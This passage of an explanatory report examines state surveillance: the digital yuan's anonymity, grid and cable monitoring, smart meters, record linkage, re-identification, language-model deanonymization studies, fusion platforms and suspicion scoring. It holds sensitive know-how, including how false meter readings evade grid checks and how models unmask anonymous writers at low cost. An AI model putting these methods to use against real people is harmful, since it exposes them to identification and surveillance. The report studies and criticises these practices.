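| Phone number only | 2,000 yuan (about $300) | 5,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| Identity card and bank account | 50,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

Prepaid cards come closest to cash. They hold up to 5,000 yuan and do not have to be registered to anyone, according to *Evaluating the Wallet-Based DCEP* (2025), a legal analysis of the system.

The PBOC calls this arrangement "controllable anonymity". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains that the authorities, not the user, have the control. Mu Changchun, who led the bank's digital currency institute, described phone-only wallets as completely anonymous to the PBOC, because data protection law stops phone companies from telling the bank who owns a number. But China has required identification for phone numbers since 2010. If the bank's analysis of payments suggests fraud, the bank can refer the wallet to the police,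 who can get the owner's name from the phone company. The wallet hides a customer's identity from shops fairly well, but anonymity from the state depends on officials following the procedure.

Mu also promised that the bank would track user data only if it suspected a crime, as Tang reported in *China's digital yuan*. Outsiders can't check this. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026), a study of privacy in about twenty such projects, found that China hasn't disclosed how the digital yuan's anonymity works or who can see the transactions. A PBOC deputy governor, quoted by the Cato Institute, said in 2020 that the bank would "grasp the entirety of information" and analyse it with AI to find money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. *The Development of Central Bank Digital Currency in China* (2021) argues that even perfect data protection is no substitute for privacy, which would mean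 not collecting identifying details about small purchases.

Some people think these fears are exaggerated. Treasury Today argues that the e-CNY creates no new danger because authorities can already trace any electronic payment. The Cato Institute's analysis includes a political argument for restraint, that rival factions wouldn't want any one person to control a complete ledger because it would expose corrupt officials. That seems plausible, but such restraint would protect powerful officials much better than a shopkeeper who gives money to a dissident.

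The e-CNY also records little of daily life so far. Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) reports 99.67 million transactions in September 2026, worth 1.87 trillion yuan. There were 230 million personal wallets at the end of 2025, so that is less than one payment a month for every two wallets. The average payment was almost 19,000 yuan, more than nine times the most that a phone-only wallet could send at once, so large transfers, probably by companies and public bodies, must make up most of the value.

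The government is trying to change this. Since January 2026, wallets registered to a real name have earned interest and anonymous ones have not, according to Xinhua Silk Road. At the initial rate of 0.05 percent, though, a full phone-only wallet would earn only five yuan a year. Rules attached to the money itself may matter more. The state already pays out some subsidies and medical insurance money in e-CNY, and according to Chhangani (2026), in *What to watch as China prepares its digital yuan for prime time*, it can follow this money in real time and restrict where people spend it. Reuters' *e-CNY* (2026) describes trials that use the currency to reduce medical insurance fraud and to track the use of green electricity. These are ordinary goals, and a subsidy restricted to medicine is easy to defend. The same mechanism could stop somebody from buying a train ticket to the capital, though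 none of the documented trials does anything like that.

### Monitoring power grids, ports and cables

Governments also have good reasons to monitor the networks themselves, because an attack on a power grid or a cable can harm millions of people. *Anomaly detection* software learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when the system behaves differently. It can catch new kinds of attack that aren't on any list of known threats, but storms, repairs and new equipment also set it off.

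Power-grid software can use physics to check for false meter readings. Voltages and flows at different points must be consistent, so a false reading at one meter conflicts with readings from nearby meters. In a simplified model, the readings *z* equal *Hx* plus noise, where *x* is the true state of the grid and the matrix *H* describes the network. The control centre computes the best estimate *x̂* of the true state and raises an alarm if the mismatch, the size of *z* − *Hx̂*, exceeds a threshold.

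Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 how to defeat this test. An attacker who knows *H* and controls enough meters can add *Hc* to the readings *z*, for any false change *c*. The estimate then becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch is *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which equals *z* − *Hx̂*, the same as before. Operators therefore have to protect some meters especially well or compare their readings with those of independent sensors.

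Attackers can also use legitimate controls. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They logged in with stolen passwords and sent commands that a real operator could have sent. Software could have detected the attack only because the commands came at an unusual time, from an unusual place or to too many substations at once. Phone companies look for similar signs, such as a router that starts sending data abroad or a foreign network that requests the locations of many subscribers.

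Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, and software at ports and at sea compares this data with their usual routes. A tanker that slows down over a cable, or stops broadcasting near one, is worth investigating. After a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed on Christmas Day 2024, Finnish authorities boarded a tanker, the *Eagle S*, within hours, suspecting that it had dragged its anchor across the seabed. A Finnish court dismissed the criminal case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Monitoring helped to find the ship quickly, but it didn't prevent the damage or show whether the crew had acted on purpose.

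Fibre-optic cables can act as vibration sensors. A device at one end sends laser pulses down the cable, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter a little light back. Vibrations from an anchor, a digger or a footstep stretch the glass slightly, which changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where along the cable the vibration occurred. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so light that returns after a thousandth of a second has gone 100 kilometres out and 100 back.

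The device has to wait for that echo before it sends the next pulse, so it can sample a 100-kilometre cable about 1,000 times a second. With a sensing point every 10 metres, that makes 10 million measurements a second, too many for a person to monitor, so software has to learn to tell an anchor from a wave or a passing ship. On undersea cables, the standard method usually reaches only the first amplifier, often less than 100 kilometres from shore, though newer methods reach further.

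Telecoms cables on land can detect people moving nearby. During the 2020 lockdown, researchers at Pennsylvania State University used fibre under their campus to measure how much walking and driving had declined. The method can't identify who is walking, but it could reveal a crowd gathering in a street that has no cameras.

### What a smart meter reveals about a home

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses, typically every 15 to 60 minutes, and sends the readings to the power company. The company can use them to find faults, plan supply and charge less when demand is low. The readings also show roughly when people get up, leave for work, come home and go on holiday.

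Finer readings of a home's power use reveal which appliances are running. George Hart developed the basic method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. His software looked for sudden steps in the total and matched them to the known patterns of devices. A fridge switches a small motor on and off all day, a washing machine goes through a cycle, and a kettle draws about three kilowatts for a few minutes.

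How much a smart meter reveals about a household depends on how often it reports. A three-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes and a 300-watt computer running for half an hour both use 0.15 kilowatt-hours, so their half-hourly readings would be the same. A meter that reports every second would show a sharp jump for the kettle. In 2012, German researchers with readings taken every two seconds could, in good conditions, identify the film playing on a television, because the screen used more power in bright scenes. Power companies could protect customers' privacy by collecting readings less often, or by combining those of many homes when they only need to plan supply.

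Officials can easily misread electricity data. A household may use a lot of power because of medical equipment, an electric car or extra guests. For years, Sacramento's public power company gave police the details of heavy users who might be growing cannabis, until a California court ruled against the practice in 2025. Police in Xinjiang have also treated unusual electricity use as grounds for suspicion.

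### Cutting people off

Whoever runs a network can usually also cut people off from it. During the 2011 uprising, Egypt's government ordered internet companies to cut service, and most of the country stayed offline for about five days. The blackout hurt businesses and hospitals as well as protesters, and a shutdown this broad gives even uninvolved people a reason to be angry. President Hosni Mubarak still resigned about two weeks after it began.

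Records tied to named people let a government be more selective than it can be with an internet blackout, which affects everyone. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts connected to truckers' protests that had blocked central Ottawa and border crossings, without a court order for each one. Few people outside the protest noticed the freezes directly. The government argued that the blockades were illegal and did serious economic harm, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that its use of emergency powers had been unreasonable.

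Canada had to work through its banks, which could make mistakes, delay or object. Stanford Law School researchers argue that such friction encourages governments to stay within the law. They write that if the PBOC had to clear every e-CNY payment, it could halt transactions on its own and freeze people out of the financial system. The PBOC can already deactivate wallets, according to *Central Bank Digital Currencies*. For now, someone who lost an e-CNY wallet could still use cash, a bank card or Alipay, so this power would become much more serious if those alternatives disappeared.

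### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

A surveillance system can also be useful to someone other than the government that ordered it. Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In 2024, American investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several of these companies, and by the end of the year the White House had counted nine.

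The hackers copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. This could show China which of its agents the FBI was watching. They also stole call records, reportedly those of more than a million people, and accessed the private communications of a much smaller number, mostly people in government or politics. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders had similarly used the interception software in Vodafone's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

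The wiretap law wasn't the only cause. The American companies had left old equipment unpatched, and at one of them a single administrator's account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Phone companies would keep call records for billing even if the police never asked for them. But a built-in interception system gives an intruder a way to listen and a list of the people the police are monitoring.

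After the intrusions, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI had complained for years that such encryption keeps out police even when they have a warrant. Encrypted apps would have stopped the hackers from listening to calls made on them, but ordinary phone calls would still have left records of who called whom.

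## How separate records are joined into one profile

To use phone, bank and tax records together, a government first has to work out which records belong to the same person. This task is called entity resolution or record linkage.

### Matching with and without an identity number

If every database stores the same identity number for each person, software can join their records just by matching that number, as the policing platform in Xinjiang can do. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the idea to Halbert Dunn, who proposed in 1946 using birth certificate numbers to join the records of each person's life into a "Book of Life". Matching by number can still fail, because clerks mistype numbers and thieves use other people's. Some people also have more than one number, including some North Carolina voters who have several registration numbers, often because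 they moved or married.

Many databases have no identifying number in common, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which can be misspelt, out of date or shared by several people. If it requires exact agreement, it misses many records that belong to the same person. Georgia's "exact match" law required voter registrations to agree exactly with driving-licence or Social Security records, so a typing error could put somebody's registration on hold.

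In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records that had no identifying number in common. Checking every birth against every marriage would have taken 3.9 billion comparisons, so they compared only records whose surnames sounded alike, a shortcut now called blocking. The computer found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong.

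### The Fellegi-Sunter method

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's approach into a general theory, which is still the basis of much record linkage. For each field, the analyst estimates two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make mistakes.
- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people.

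Agreement on a field adds a weight of log₂(*m*/*u*), and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the records match.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.00005 | +14.26 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0.0005 | +10.81 | −3.32 |

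Suppose police compare a suspect's record with one taken at random from a register of ten million people, in which the suspect appears once. Before they compare any fields, the odds of a match are about one in ten million. Agreement on all three fields adds 34.96 points, which multiplies the odds by 950 × 19,600 × 1,800, or about 33.5 billion, to about 3,350 to 1 in favour of a match. But if the suspect has moved and the postcode differs, the odds drop to about 0.19 to 1, a 16 percent chance.

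The software links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves as few pairs as possible for people to check. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the choice of thresholds as subjective. As with face recognition, the choice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

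Odds of 3,350 to 1 still leave many errors in a large population. If an agency linked two registers of the same ten million people and required all three fields to match, it would make about 8.4 million correct links and 2,500 false ones. It would also miss 1.6 million people whose records differ in at least one field.

### When the fields are not independent

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, both for records of the same person and for records of different people. Otherwise the software counts some evidence twice. For example, twins who live together usually share a surname, a birth date and a postcode. If one person in 100 has a twin whose record agrees on all three fields, linking the two registers would produce about 100,000 false links instead of 2,500. The true odds that a typical link is correct would then be about 80 to 1. For links involving twins, the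 odds would be roughly even, although the formula would still give 3,350 to 1.

Dependence between fields also causes missed matches. A woman who marries may change her surname and postcode in the same month, and the software counts the two changes as separate evidence that she is a different person. According to Binette and Steorts, modelling this dependence improves accuracy when the fields distinguish people poorly but makes little difference otherwise. In the twins' case, adding the first name would probably help more than a better formula.

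### Why removing names fails

Organisations often remove names from data before they sell or publish it, but the remaining fields can still identify individuals. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. A ZIP code has roughly 10,000 residents on average, while an 80-year range of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations, so most residents have a unique combination. Anyone with a list of names and the same three fields, such as a voter register, can match the records and restore the names.

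Movements are even more distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which located each phone only to the nearest antenna and hour. Four points picked at random from a person's record were enough to single out 95 percent of people, because no one else's record contained all four. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

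Critics objected that people who look unique in a small dataset would blend in among a whole country's population. One critic, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four location points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with records of a million people. El Emam's method predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of them, but the true figure was about 70 percent. For 60 million people, the paper's own model estimated that four points would single out 93 percent. That figure is an extrapolation, and the minimum the paper could prove was 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five.

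To put a name to a unique record, an analyst needs some named sightings to compare it with. Home and work addresses may be enough. One study cited in *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* found that someone with these addresses could identify up to 35 percent of a network's users from the two towers their phones used most. Celebrities' trips have been identified in supposedly anonymous New York taxi data from cab numbers in paparazzi photographs. A government can make such matches more easily. Four plate-reader sightings of a car, for example, give the times, places and registered owner, and may be enough to find the owner's phone in a data broker's files.

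### Language models that identify anonymous writers

People also reveal their identities in what they write, but until recently an investigator needed hours to work out who was behind an anonymous account. Du, Li and colleagues automated most of this work in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025). They had several copies of a language model plan the search, fetch posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. From the posts of 250 very active Reddit users, the system inferred an average of 86 details each, including one man's height, which he had hinted at by worrying whether he would fit into a small car. The researchers then entered details of the ten most identifiable users into LinkedIn's search filters. The filters left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one for a user whose location, occupation, education and gender were known. The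 researchers couldn't check these matches against users' true identities.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, designed tests with known answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model that could search the web. The model identified 226 people correctly (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

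For larger searches, the researchers had a model summarise every account and convert the summary into a list of numbers, much as face recognition software makes a template. They compared these lists to find the 100 most similar accounts, then used other models to choose the best candidate and score their confidence in the match. The system searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its guesses were right, it found 45.1 percent of the owners, while an older statistical method found 0.1 percent.

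The more someone writes online, the easier they are to identify. In a test that matched Reddit users across two sets of forums using only the films they discussed, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90 percent of its guesses correct.

These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and in the main tests everyone the system looked for was in the candidate pool. In another Reddit test, the researchers estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9 percent of those matches, though an estimate for such rare matches is very noisy.

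Language models don't always beat older methods at identifying people in anonymous data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attack on anonymous film ratings published by Netflix. Given two slightly altered ratings and a pool of 1,000 users, GPT-5 found the right person 79.2 percent of the time, Claude 4.5 53.3 percent, and the older method 56 to 60 percent. A web-searching model also identified ten people from 40 old AOL search histories, which the researchers had picked because they contained many clues. Identifying someone this way links their name to everything in the search history, including any searches about illness, debt or divorce.

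Interviews can also identify people. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined 24 in which scientists discussed published work and matched six to specific publications. Each took about four minutes and cost under 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have only one author and so point directly to the interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

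Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five best model set-ups each identified the person behind 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Replacing names with blanks did little to prevent this. In a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, at least one still identified the person 85.3 percent of the time, because a job, a project and a date can identify someone without a name.

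The people behind these artificial interviews all had a public presence online. When Wen and Li used a smaller model to examine Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The risk for an ordinary person is probably much closer to that figure than to 48 percent, though it will rise as models improve and more documents go online. Mistakes can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the interview, because when the right person appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose them, it usually named somebody else.

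Two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download, so a government could run them without a company's permission. But a government often won't need a language model to identify the person behind an account. Ball points out that using an X account once to log in to a delivery service can tie the account to a name and address. A government can also order a platform to reveal the phone number behind an account. Language models are most useful when the platform is abroad, refuses to help or doesn't know who the user is.

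### Contact graphs and co-location

Link analysis is the study of connections between people. Its basic tool is a contact graph, which has a point for each person and a line between any two who have, for example, called or paid each other. In a Swedish police register described in *The Complexity of Crime Network Data*, each line is weighted by the number of times that link occurs in the police's list. Software can then find tightly connected groups, people with many contacts, and people with high betweenness, who lie on the shortest paths between others. Somebody who makes few calls may still have high betweenness if they are the only connection between a student group and a trade union.

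In 2013 the sociologist Kieran Healy showed how little data is needed to find a well-connected person. He used membership lists for seven organisations in revolutionary Boston, covering 254 men. Let *A* be a table with a row for each man, a column for each organisation, and a 1 wherever a man was a member. Multiplying *A* by its transpose, *A*ᵀ (the same table with rows and columns swapped), gives the number of organisations each pair of men had in common. In the resulting graph, the man with the highest betweenness (how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others) was Paul Revere, who rode out in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming. Healy knew whom he was looking for, but an analyst who didn't would also have had to consider the other well-connected men, some of whom may have mattered much less.

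Co-location analysis links records by matching places and times. Two phones at a remote farmhouse at night are much better evidence of a meeting than two phones in a stadium at the same hour. Two phones that always travel together may belong to one person, so an agency can use this pattern to connect an unregistered phone to its owner. The Snowden documents described Co-Traveler, an NSA programme for finding phones that travel together.

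Chance is a serious problem when phones are linked by location. A million phones make about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance for each pair would still occur in about 500,000 of them. Neighbours and commuters who have never spoken will also be near each other hundreds of times.

### How fusion platforms are built

Each agency organises its data in its own way. One database may have a row for every arrest and a column called "DOB", while another has a row for every vehicle and a column called "owner_birth_date". A fusion platform puts a shared data model over these databases so users can search them as if they were one.

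The US company Palantir, which works for US immigration authorities, calls its data model the Ontology. Palantir describes the basic task as mapping existing data sources into objects, properties and links. For a police force, the objects might be people, cars, phones and addresses. A car's properties would include its colour and plate, and a link would connect it to its owner. Engineers set up the mapping for each database, and entity resolution determines which rows belong to the same person. An officer can then go from a car to its owner, to the owner's phone and to the people that phone has called, without knowing which agency supplied each fact.

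The model also includes actions. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, these can be complex updates "written back to operational and edge systems in real time". A police force could use this to let an officer reading a profile add the person's car to a watchlist without opening another program or asking a colleague.

Agencies can also search many databases together without merging the records. Britain's Police National Database, launched in 2011, combines more than 230 separate sets of records, and *Intelligence-led policing in the 21st Century* explains that one search term covers them all. An officer who sees separate results can judge whether they concern the same person, a decision that has already been made in a merged profile.

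Britain created its database after Ian Huntley murdered two girls in Soham in 2002. He had got a job as a school caretaker even though another police force knew of several allegations of sexual offences against him. An official inquiry recommended a national system so that police could find such records. The case is probably the best argument for joining data, since each force had only some of the information and nobody combined it in time.

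### How one wrong link spreads

Suppose software merges a teacher's records with those of a fraud suspect who has the same name and birth date. The suspect's phone number is now in the teacher's profile, so the suspect's contacts appear to be hers, and her sister seems to be one step away from a gang of fraudsters. Because the merged profile has two addresses and two phone numbers, more records will match it, perhaps including those of a stranger who used to live at the suspect's address.

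One false link can merge two large groups of correctly linked records, because identity is transitive. If records A and B belong to one person, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. Even when each link is very likely to be right, the risk of an error grows with the number of links. If a profile depends on 20 links, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

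In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said that his name matched one on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion, which produced the report, had wrongly linked him to the list by comparing only first and last names. The US Supreme Court noted in its 2021 judgment on the case that the company had put similar alerts in the files of more than 8,000 people. TransUnion could have ruled out many of these matches by also comparing birth dates, which credit files usually contain.

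An entry can also affect how people read the rest of a profile. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police officer in a control room who looked up a young boy, saw him listed as a "suspect of theft" in the latest entry, and described him as a pickpocket. The entry also affected how she interpreted the earlier ones. This was a single observation during an interview, and an officer on the street could have checked the record against what they saw. But an officer who reads a wrongly merged profile may react the same way and treat unrelated entries as further evidence.

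A well-designed platform records where each fact came from, so that an analyst can undo a merge. It can also check whether a whole group of records is consistent, for instance by blocking a merge when the birth dates differ. Undoing a merge doesn't recall copies already sent to other agencies, and it comes too late for someone the police have already arrested.

### What only joined records reveal

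Joined records can reveal something that isn't in any of the original databases. Suppose a ministry with 10,000 employees wants to find out who leaked a document to a reporter. Its computer logs show that 200 people opened the document. Location data shows that 500 employees were in the reporter's neighbourhood on the evening of the leak, and card records show that 100 had recently bought a second phone. All of these are ordinary things to do, and each list is far too long to investigate closely.

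If the three lists were independent, the expected number of innocent employees on all of them would be 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.1. The ministry would therefore have good reason to suspect anyone on all three, even though no single record connects that person to the leak. But the lists may not be independent. If the people who work on the document tend to live near the reporter and the ministry has just told them to get a separate phone for work, several innocent employees could be on all three.

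## How AI reads messages and flags suspects

Call records might show that a ministry employee phoned a reporter for twenty minutes, but not whether they discussed a leaked document or their children's school. Finding that out used to require a person to listen to the call. Language models can now process the words of a whole population, and other programs can use the results to score people by how suspicious they seem.

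### From a phone call to an answer

If an agency intercepts a call in a language its analyst doesn't speak, a speech recognition program can first *transcribe* the call and mark who spoke when. Another model *translates* the text. A classifier then *labels* it, perhaps as family news, a drug deal or a plan to attend a protest. Older classifiers needed many labelled examples of each topic, but a large language model can work from a description in ordinary words, so officials can start looking for something new the same day. The model can also *summarise* the call in two sentences and *rank* it against the day's other calls, so the analyst sees the most relevant ones first.

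Analysts can then ask questions about everything the agency has stored. Software searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Ori Goshen, who helps run the Israeli company AI21 Labs, says in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) that an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met. He warns that the answers often make no sense.

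Flock is testing a similar tool on movement data. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that police can ask it for possible witnesses based on the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood, without specifying a crime. The tool can combine camera records with case files, emergency call logs and commercial identity data. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, points out that asking the software whether there are any criminal patterns will produce different results from telling it to find some. Flock says the finished product may differ from the test version.

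A mistake at one step carries over into the next. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker because Facebook's software had translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him after a few hours. An Arabic speaker would have spotted the error immediately, but agencies use machine translation so that they need fewer Arabic speakers.

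Outsiders know little about how often intelligence agencies use these tools. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The campaign group had to rely on leaks, procurement requests and officials' public statements.

### What it would cost to read everyone

Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007, from recordings of university students, that people speak about 16,000 words a day. That is about 21,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process and AI companies charge for. A country of 100 million people would therefore speak about 2.1 trillion tokens a day.

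According to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens in October 2026. At that price, reading everything once would cost $210,000 a day, or about $77 million a year, and half as much if the agency could wait for the results. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours could read what seven or eight people say in a day, so the same job would take about 13 million readers.

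But reading is only part of the work. The table adds some other tasks, using CostBench's figures for gpt-6-luna and OpenAI's *Pricing* for transcription and the stronger model.

| Task for 100 million people | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text once | gpt-6-luna, $0.10 per million tokens | $210,000 |
| Writing a daily summary of each person | 200 tokens each, $0.50 per million | $10,000 |
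| Translating everything | 2.1 trillion tokens of output, $0.50 per million | $1.05 million |
| Reading with a stronger model | gpt-6-astra, $10 per million tokens | $21 million |
| Transcribing the speech | 107 minutes each, $0.003 a minute | $32 million |

Transcription would cost about 150 times as much as reading. A model that accepts sound directly could be much cheaper. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens, for text or audio, for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If each second of sound uses 25 tokens, as it does in one of Google's translation models, listening to everyone would cost about $4.8 million a day. Texts and emails are the cheapest messages to read because they need no transcription.

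The estimate also assumes that the government has recordings. People say most of their 16,000 words face to face, where no phone network picks them up, and encryption protects many of the messages they send. Recording all that speech would require microphones nearly everywhere. Storage costs extra, and answering a new question may require processing the text again. If a model reread each person's past month of words every day to understand what they were referring to, it would process about 30 times as much text.

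If the software flagged one person in a thousand each day, analysts would then have 100,000 cases to review. At ten minutes a case, that would take about 2,100 full-time analysts, whose salaries could easily exceed the $77 million bill for reading the messages.

An intelligence agency probably wouldn't send its intercepts to a commercial service, but it could run a downloadable model on its own computers. Published commercial prices are only a rough guide to what that would cost, though they are low enough that reading the text is no longer the main obstacle for a government that already has it.

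### Unit 8200's language model

+972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's main interception unit, was training its own large language model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it.

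OpenAI had refused to let the unit connect its model to an internal, offline system, and the available models handled formal Arabic but not the dialects people use on the phone. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, reservists from technology companies brought the missing expertise. Transcripts of ordinary spoken Arabic are scarce online, so even a call telling someone to come out of school was valuable for training. The tool was therefore trained on the calls of people nobody suspected of anything, and it could later help to make others suspects.

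The unit already used smaller models to transcribe, translate and classify conversations. Two sources said these models let the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another source described a model that searched for words indicating "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts in Hebrew without going through the unit's language centres, and choose people to arrest from growing lists.

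Most of these claims come from anonymous sources. The officer who led the project confirmed its existence in a public lecture, but he didn't confirm the account of the arrests. The army declined to answer specific questions and said professionals supervise the use of such tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

The army also relied on American companies. Its use of Microsoft products, including AI translation, soared after the October attack, according to *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Manila Bulletin. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

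In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in September 2025 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporters' story and had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. Microsoft had examined only its own business records, such as bills and emails, because its privacy commitments stopped it from opening a customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information the company couldn't access.

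The withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to reporting by *The Guardian* reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025). Microsoft's contract terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but they were hard to enforce because the company couldn't see the customer's files.

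### Rules, anomalies and learned scores

Once an agency has labelled calls, located phones and joined records, it can score people for suspicion. A *rule-based* system adds points for characteristics that officials choose, as police in Xinjiang did. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, found that the US Border Patrol had stopped people for behaviour such as using back roads, driving a rental car or making short trips to the border region. Anyone who can see the rules can check them, but smugglers who learn the rules can avoid triggering them.

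An *anomaly-based* system looks for unusual behaviour, as power-grid software does. The Border Patrol studies what it calls "patterns of life" in licence-plate-reader records and looks for abnormal routes. Most unusual behaviour is legal, so such a system will also flag people who have done nothing wrong, such as a nurse who switches to night shifts.

In a *learned* system, a program works out from past cases which characteristics matter. One common form is:

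score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Each *x* is a fact about the person, such as the number of border trips last month. The program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that past offenders score close to 1 and everyone else close to 0.

The records used to train the program show who police caught, which may not be the same as who broke the law. If officers mostly searched young men, most recorded offenders will be young men, and the program will give young men higher scores. Officers then search more of them, find more offences and add those to the training data. With political offences, there may be no independent fact to predict, because the authorities decide what counts as extremism.

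### The base-rate problem

Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are plotting an attack, and software flags 99 percent of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1 percent of the people it flags will be plotters.

In general, if *p* is the share of plotters in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

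precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The precision is low because *p* is only one in 100,000. With so few plotters, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of innocent people produces more false alarms than there are plotters. The example's 99 percent detection rate is also optimistic. Nobody could be confident of that rate when the software has so few plotters to learn from, and real plotters try to look ordinary.

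A second review can help a lot. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the plotters on the list and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent people:

| Stage | Plotters on the list | Innocent people on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Second review, independent errors | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Second review that confirms 20% of the innocent | 89 | 2,000 | 4% |

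The 47 percent figure is correct only if the two stages make independent errors, so that the reviewer is no more likely to wrongly suspect an innocent person the software has flagged than any other innocent person. That is doubtful, because the first stage has picked out the 10,000 innocent people who look most like plotters. A journalist who phones militants for work will probably look suspicious to the reviewer for the same reason the software flagged her. If a database has wrongly merged someone's records with a criminal's, both stages may rely on the same mistake.

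Reviewers also tend to trust the machine. +972 Magazine's earlier investigations described Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants for the army to bomb. The army knew Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, yet sources said human approval was only a "rubber stamp". An agency could make the second review more independent by using different evidence and hiding the first score. It could also test reviewers by secretly adding people chosen at random and counting how many they confirm as suspects.

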